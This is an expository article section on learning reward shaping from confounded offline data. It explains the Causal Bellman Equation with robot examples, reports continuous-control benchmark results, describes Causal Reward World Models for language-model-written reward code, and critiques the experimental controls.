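A log of someone else's actions can also mislead because of a confounder, such as a slippery surface that only the operator noticed. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes this as a confounded Markov decision process. At each step, the recorded action, the reward and the next state all depend on both the state $s$ and a randomly drawn hidden condition $u$. The learner must choose its actions based on $s$ alone.

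In one example, a robot walks down a hallway with small or big steps. When it is unstable, the right step size depends on a hidden condition. A competent demonstrator senses the condition and always chooses the right step size, while an incompetent one always chooses the wrong size.

| Estimate | Value when unstable | Value when stable |
|---|---|---|
| True best value for the learner | 5.0 | 5.5 |
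| Standard method, competent log | 10 | 10 |
| Standard method, incompetent log | −23 | −42 |
| Causal bound, both logs | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Instability looks harmless in the competent log because that log contains no wrong steps. In the incompetent log, stability looks like the worse state, so a potential based on that log would penalise the robot for steadying itself. The causal bound is far too high in both states, but the difference between its two values is exactly right at 0.5, and that difference guides a shaped agent.

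### The Causal Bellman Equation

Juliani and colleagues extended this bound to endless, discounted tasks. With $a$ for the action, their Causal Bellman Equation is

$$\overline V(s) = \max_a \Big[ P(a\mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\overline V(s')]\big) + P(\neg a\mid s)\big(b + \gamma \max_{s'} \overline V(s')\big) \Big]$$

- $\overline V(s)$ is an upper bound on the best value the learner can achieve from state $s$.
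- $P(a\mid s)$ is how often the log shows action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(\neg a\mid s)$ is how often it shows something else.
- $\tilde R(s,a)$ is the average recorded reward for $a$ in $s$, and the expectation runs over the next states that the log shows after $a$.
- $b$ is the largest reward possible in one step, and $\max_{s'} \overline V(s')$ is the highest bound of any state.

The first bracket covers the hidden conditions in which the operator chose $a$, so the log records what happened. The second covers the conditions in which the operator did something else. The log doesn't record what $a$ would have done there, so the bracket uses the best case, the largest reward followed by a move to the best state. An ordinary Bellman equation omits the second bracket and treats the recorded outcomes of $a$ as typical.

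Suppose a gripper is one step from grasping a cup, either from above or from the side. A grasp earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the terms for later value are zero. The surface is slippery 20% of the time, and only the operator can see when it is. For a grasp from above, the operator moves slowly on slippery surfaces and fast on dry ones. For a grasp from the side, the surface makes no difference, and the operator picks either speed at random.

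| Position and speed | Share of log | Recorded success | Bound | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above, slow | 20% | 50% | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90 | 86% |
| Above, fast | 80% | 60% | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 | 50% |
| Side, slow | 50% | 70% | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 | 70% |
| Side, fast | 50% | 70% | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 | 70% |

Moving slowly from above is the best action because it would succeed 95% of the time on dry surfaces, but the operator tried it only on slippery ones. Taking the log at face value gives the position above the cup a value of 0.60 and the position beside it 0.70. The bounds are 0.90 for the position above and 0.85 for the one beside it, which puts them in the correct order.

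The bound can serve as a potential, $\Phi(s) = \overline V(s)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from the side to above then changes the reward by $0.99 \times 0.90 - 0.85 = +0.04$. With the naive values as the potential, the same move would change it by $0.99 \times 0.60 - 0.70 = -0.11$. By the theorem about potentials, the best policy is the same in both cases, so a bad estimate should at worst slow learning.

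The bound can rank states in the wrong order. If the operator had moved slowly from the side only 10% of the time, that action would have a bound of $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.97$, and the side would look better. A high bound can mean that a state is good or that the log has little data on it. Since the bound from one log is never below that log's naive estimate, the useful bounds for the walking robot must come from the incompetent demonstrator. Li and colleagues take the lowest bound across logs, which makes a varied set of demonstrators valuable.

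### Eighteen tests with hidden sensors

With continuous actions, the probability of any exact torque is zero, so the first bracket vanishes and the bound becomes $b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, a constant that gives no guidance. Juliani and colleagues therefore trained networks on a looser version. They replaced the two probabilities with densities from a fitted bell curve, averaged over recorded actions instead of taking the best one, and searched for the best next state only among nearby ones. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 (it reaches about 4 for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1), and it depends on the units of torque. Because of these three changes, the proof no longer guarantees that the learned potential is an upper bound.

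The experiments depart from the theorem in two more ways. The theorem assumes a hidden condition that is redrawn at each step, but the experiments hide quantities such as joint angles, which carry over from one step to the next. The published settings also list a discount of 1 in the shaping term but 0.99 for the learner, so strict invariance is lost.

The tests cover 18 settings across Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, a four-legged Ant and two Adroit hand tasks. In each setting, SAC learns without one or more of the state measurements that the log's policies used. The competing methods include shaping with potentials from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low, and a recurrent SAC agent that remembers recent observations and uses no shaping. The table shows the best average return during training, with standard deviations across seeds.

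| Hidden from the learner | Plain SAC | CQL potential | Causal potential | Recurrent SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 ± 1,123 | 1,096 ± 481 | 2,762 ± 836 | 2,432 ± 1,067 |
| Hopper, rotation speeds of torso and joints | 372 ± 19 | 422 ± 43 | 1,442 ± 1,449 | 3,468 ± 124 |
| HalfCheetah, angle of the front tip | 2,013 ± 32 | 2,039 ± 31 | 2,055 ± 24 | 7,957 ± 645 |
| Walker2D, forward speed | 3,640 ± 208 | 3,766 ± 259 | 4,295 ± 373 | 1,105 ± 51 |
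| All 18, mean relative to plain SAC | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.93 |
| All 18, interquartile mean | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results, is the better summary here because a single setting greatly raises the causal potential's mean of 1.29. In the Hopper without rotation speeds, the causal potential's return was nearly four times that of plain SAC but varied enormously between seeds. Without that setting, the mean falls to 1.14. The causal potential came first in 8 of the 18 settings and beat plain SAC by more than 10% in 7. Juliani and colleagues also used the results in each environment to choose its weight on the shaping term, and plain SAC has no such weight to tune.

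The recurrent agent's results vary even more. It came first in five settings, often by a wide margin, but learned almost nothing useful on Walker2D and Ant. Its results come from three seeds per setting instead of five. Where it works, memory probably lets the agent infer the missing measurement from earlier observations, which solves the problem more directly than a corrected potential does. No experiment combined memory with a corrected potential.

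Shaping sometimes mattered most late in training. On the Adroit door task, plain SAC and the agent with the causal potential reached similar best returns, 1,472 and 1,725 respectively. By the last step, plain SAC had fallen to 71, while the agent with the causal potential was still at 1,289.

### Causal Reward World Models

Language models that write reward code can also mistake correlates for causes. A model asked for a reward for lifting a pot with two robot hands may add a term for the pot's speed, which sounds relevant but gives a noisy signal that stalls training. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, try to filter out such terms in advance. They learn a graph whose nodes are the task score and common reward components, such as object position, grasp and contact force. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second.

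The data come from 14 simulated tasks for a pair of five-fingered hands. Yang and colleagues collected about 140 rewards from Eureka and a similar system called URDP, and gave each reward 30 random sets of weights. They then trained a policy on each of the 4,200 results, recording its final score and the value of every component at each step. The graph takes shape in two stages:

1. A pretrained model for causal discovery looks at the weights and scores and proposes a rough graph $W_0$, with a confidence $C$ for each arrow.
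2. A second program refines this into the final graph $W$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s_t - \big(W \odot (1 + T(s_{t-1}))\big)\,s_{t-1}\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,h(W) + \kappa\,\big\lVert C \odot (W - W_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ lists the component values at step $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The first term measures how well the graph predicts the next values from the current ones. The network $T$ can temporarily strengthen or weaken an arrow, for instance during a brief contact, so that these moments don't distort the permanent graph. The second term penalizes loops. The third keeps high-confidence arrows close to the rough graph and leaves low-confidence ones free to change.

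For a new task, a language model receives the task description and a list of the graph's strong arrows. It may use only components that have a path to the score. For example, grip and object position can both appear in the reward if the graph links grip to object position and object position to the score. The coefficient for lifting speed must be zero if no path leads from it to the score.

On six tasks held out from the graph's training, the resulting rewards led to an average success rate of 85%, comparable to URDP after one to four rounds of revision. Rewards based on a graph that a language model guessed from the task description led to 9%. Yang and colleagues describe the method as zero-shot because it makes no revisions based on results. It still generates 16 candidate rewards per task, and someone has to train policies to find out which work.

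The graph also transferred to three single-arm tasks in another simulator, with success rates of 64%, 89% and 80%. For a real robot, Yang and colleagues recorded 25 successes and 25 failures by remote control on each of three tasks. Rewards written with the graph scored the success higher than the failure in about 96% of pairs, compared with 54%, close to chance, for rewards written without it. They did not train a policy on the real robot, and the feeding task showed that a reward can rank recorded attempts almost perfectly and still train a bad policy.

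The 4,200 runs took roughly 50 hours on eight large GPUs. One round of Eureka takes about an hour on the same hardware, so the graph saves compute overall once it has replaced four-round searches on a dozen or so tasks. The graph covers only the components included in the 4,200 runs. A task involving liquids or soft objects would need new components and more training runs.

### Causal structure or better data

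A reward fitted to correlations relies on them still holding under the trained policy. Methods for correlated proxies keep the policy near a reference policy to make this more likely. Causal methods don't need that restriction, but they need information that passive records lack, such as a person's reason for a preference, a limit on the reward or a set of deliberate experiments. These methods also define causes differently. Hwang and colleagues treat a cause as whatever a person's preference depends on. The Causal Bellman Equation concerns the effect of an action regardless of who chose it. The graph of Yang and colleagues is meant to show which reward components help training succeed. Good results for one of these methods are therefore only weak evidence for the others.

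The cube experiment is the cleanest comparison, because both rewards are learned from the same preferences and have the same form. Li and colleagues ran a similarly direct test in windy grid worlds. The demonstrator crossed between patches of lava only when the air was still, but the logs didn't record the wind. They gave the same learner potentials computed from these logs, using either the causal bound or naive values. In the three worlds with lava, only the causal potential led the learner efficiently to the safe route. In an empty world, where the wind hardly mattered, all the potentials did about equally well, as expected if the benefit comes from correcting for the confounder.

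The continuous-control comparison with CQL is harder to interpret. Both potentials come from the same logs, but CQL is pessimistic by design and the causal bound is optimistic, and optimism alone can help an agent explore. Testing an optimistic potential that ignores confounding would separate the effect of optimism from the effect of accounting for confounding, but the experiments don't include one.

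Causal Reward World Models lacks an even simpler control, which is to give the language model an ordinary regression of score on reward weights instead of the graph. Because the weights were random, that regression would already estimate causal effects. If the language model did as well with it, the result would be due to the 4,200 training runs rather than the graph. Versions of the graph without one of its main parts reached only 35% to 38% success, so how the graph is fitted clearly matters, but none of them tests a model without a graph.

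Better data coverage explains part of the gains elsewhere. In the feeding task, increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 44% to 60%, although more preferences barely helped in Reacher. In the cube tasks with camera images, a reward learned without reasons from two tasks ranked 17% of the picking pairs correctly after the colour swap. Learning from four tasks raised this to 53%, and adding reasons to those four raised it to 96%. More varied data and stated reasons therefore each helped a lot, while more comparisons of the same kind hardly helped the rewards learned without reasons. Nobody tested the obvious alternative of adding a few comparisons between a large blue cube and a small red one.

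Causal analysis can also show which data to add or remove. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically from demonstrations in which each motion appeared with one background colour. A method that compared failed states with successful ones attributed the failures to a stacked book that was present but did not cause them. Another method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background. With rebalanced data, the robot succeeded in 84% of attempts. The robot copied demonstrations rather than learning a reward, but preference data could be rebalanced in the same way.

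A hidden confounder biases every new entry in the same way, so a longer log of the same kind doesn't help. The learner can correct this bias through its own attempts, because it chooses its actions without knowing the hidden condition and the results show what those actions achieve on average. A good potential shortens this period of trial and error, which matters most when every failed attempt adds wear to a real robot.
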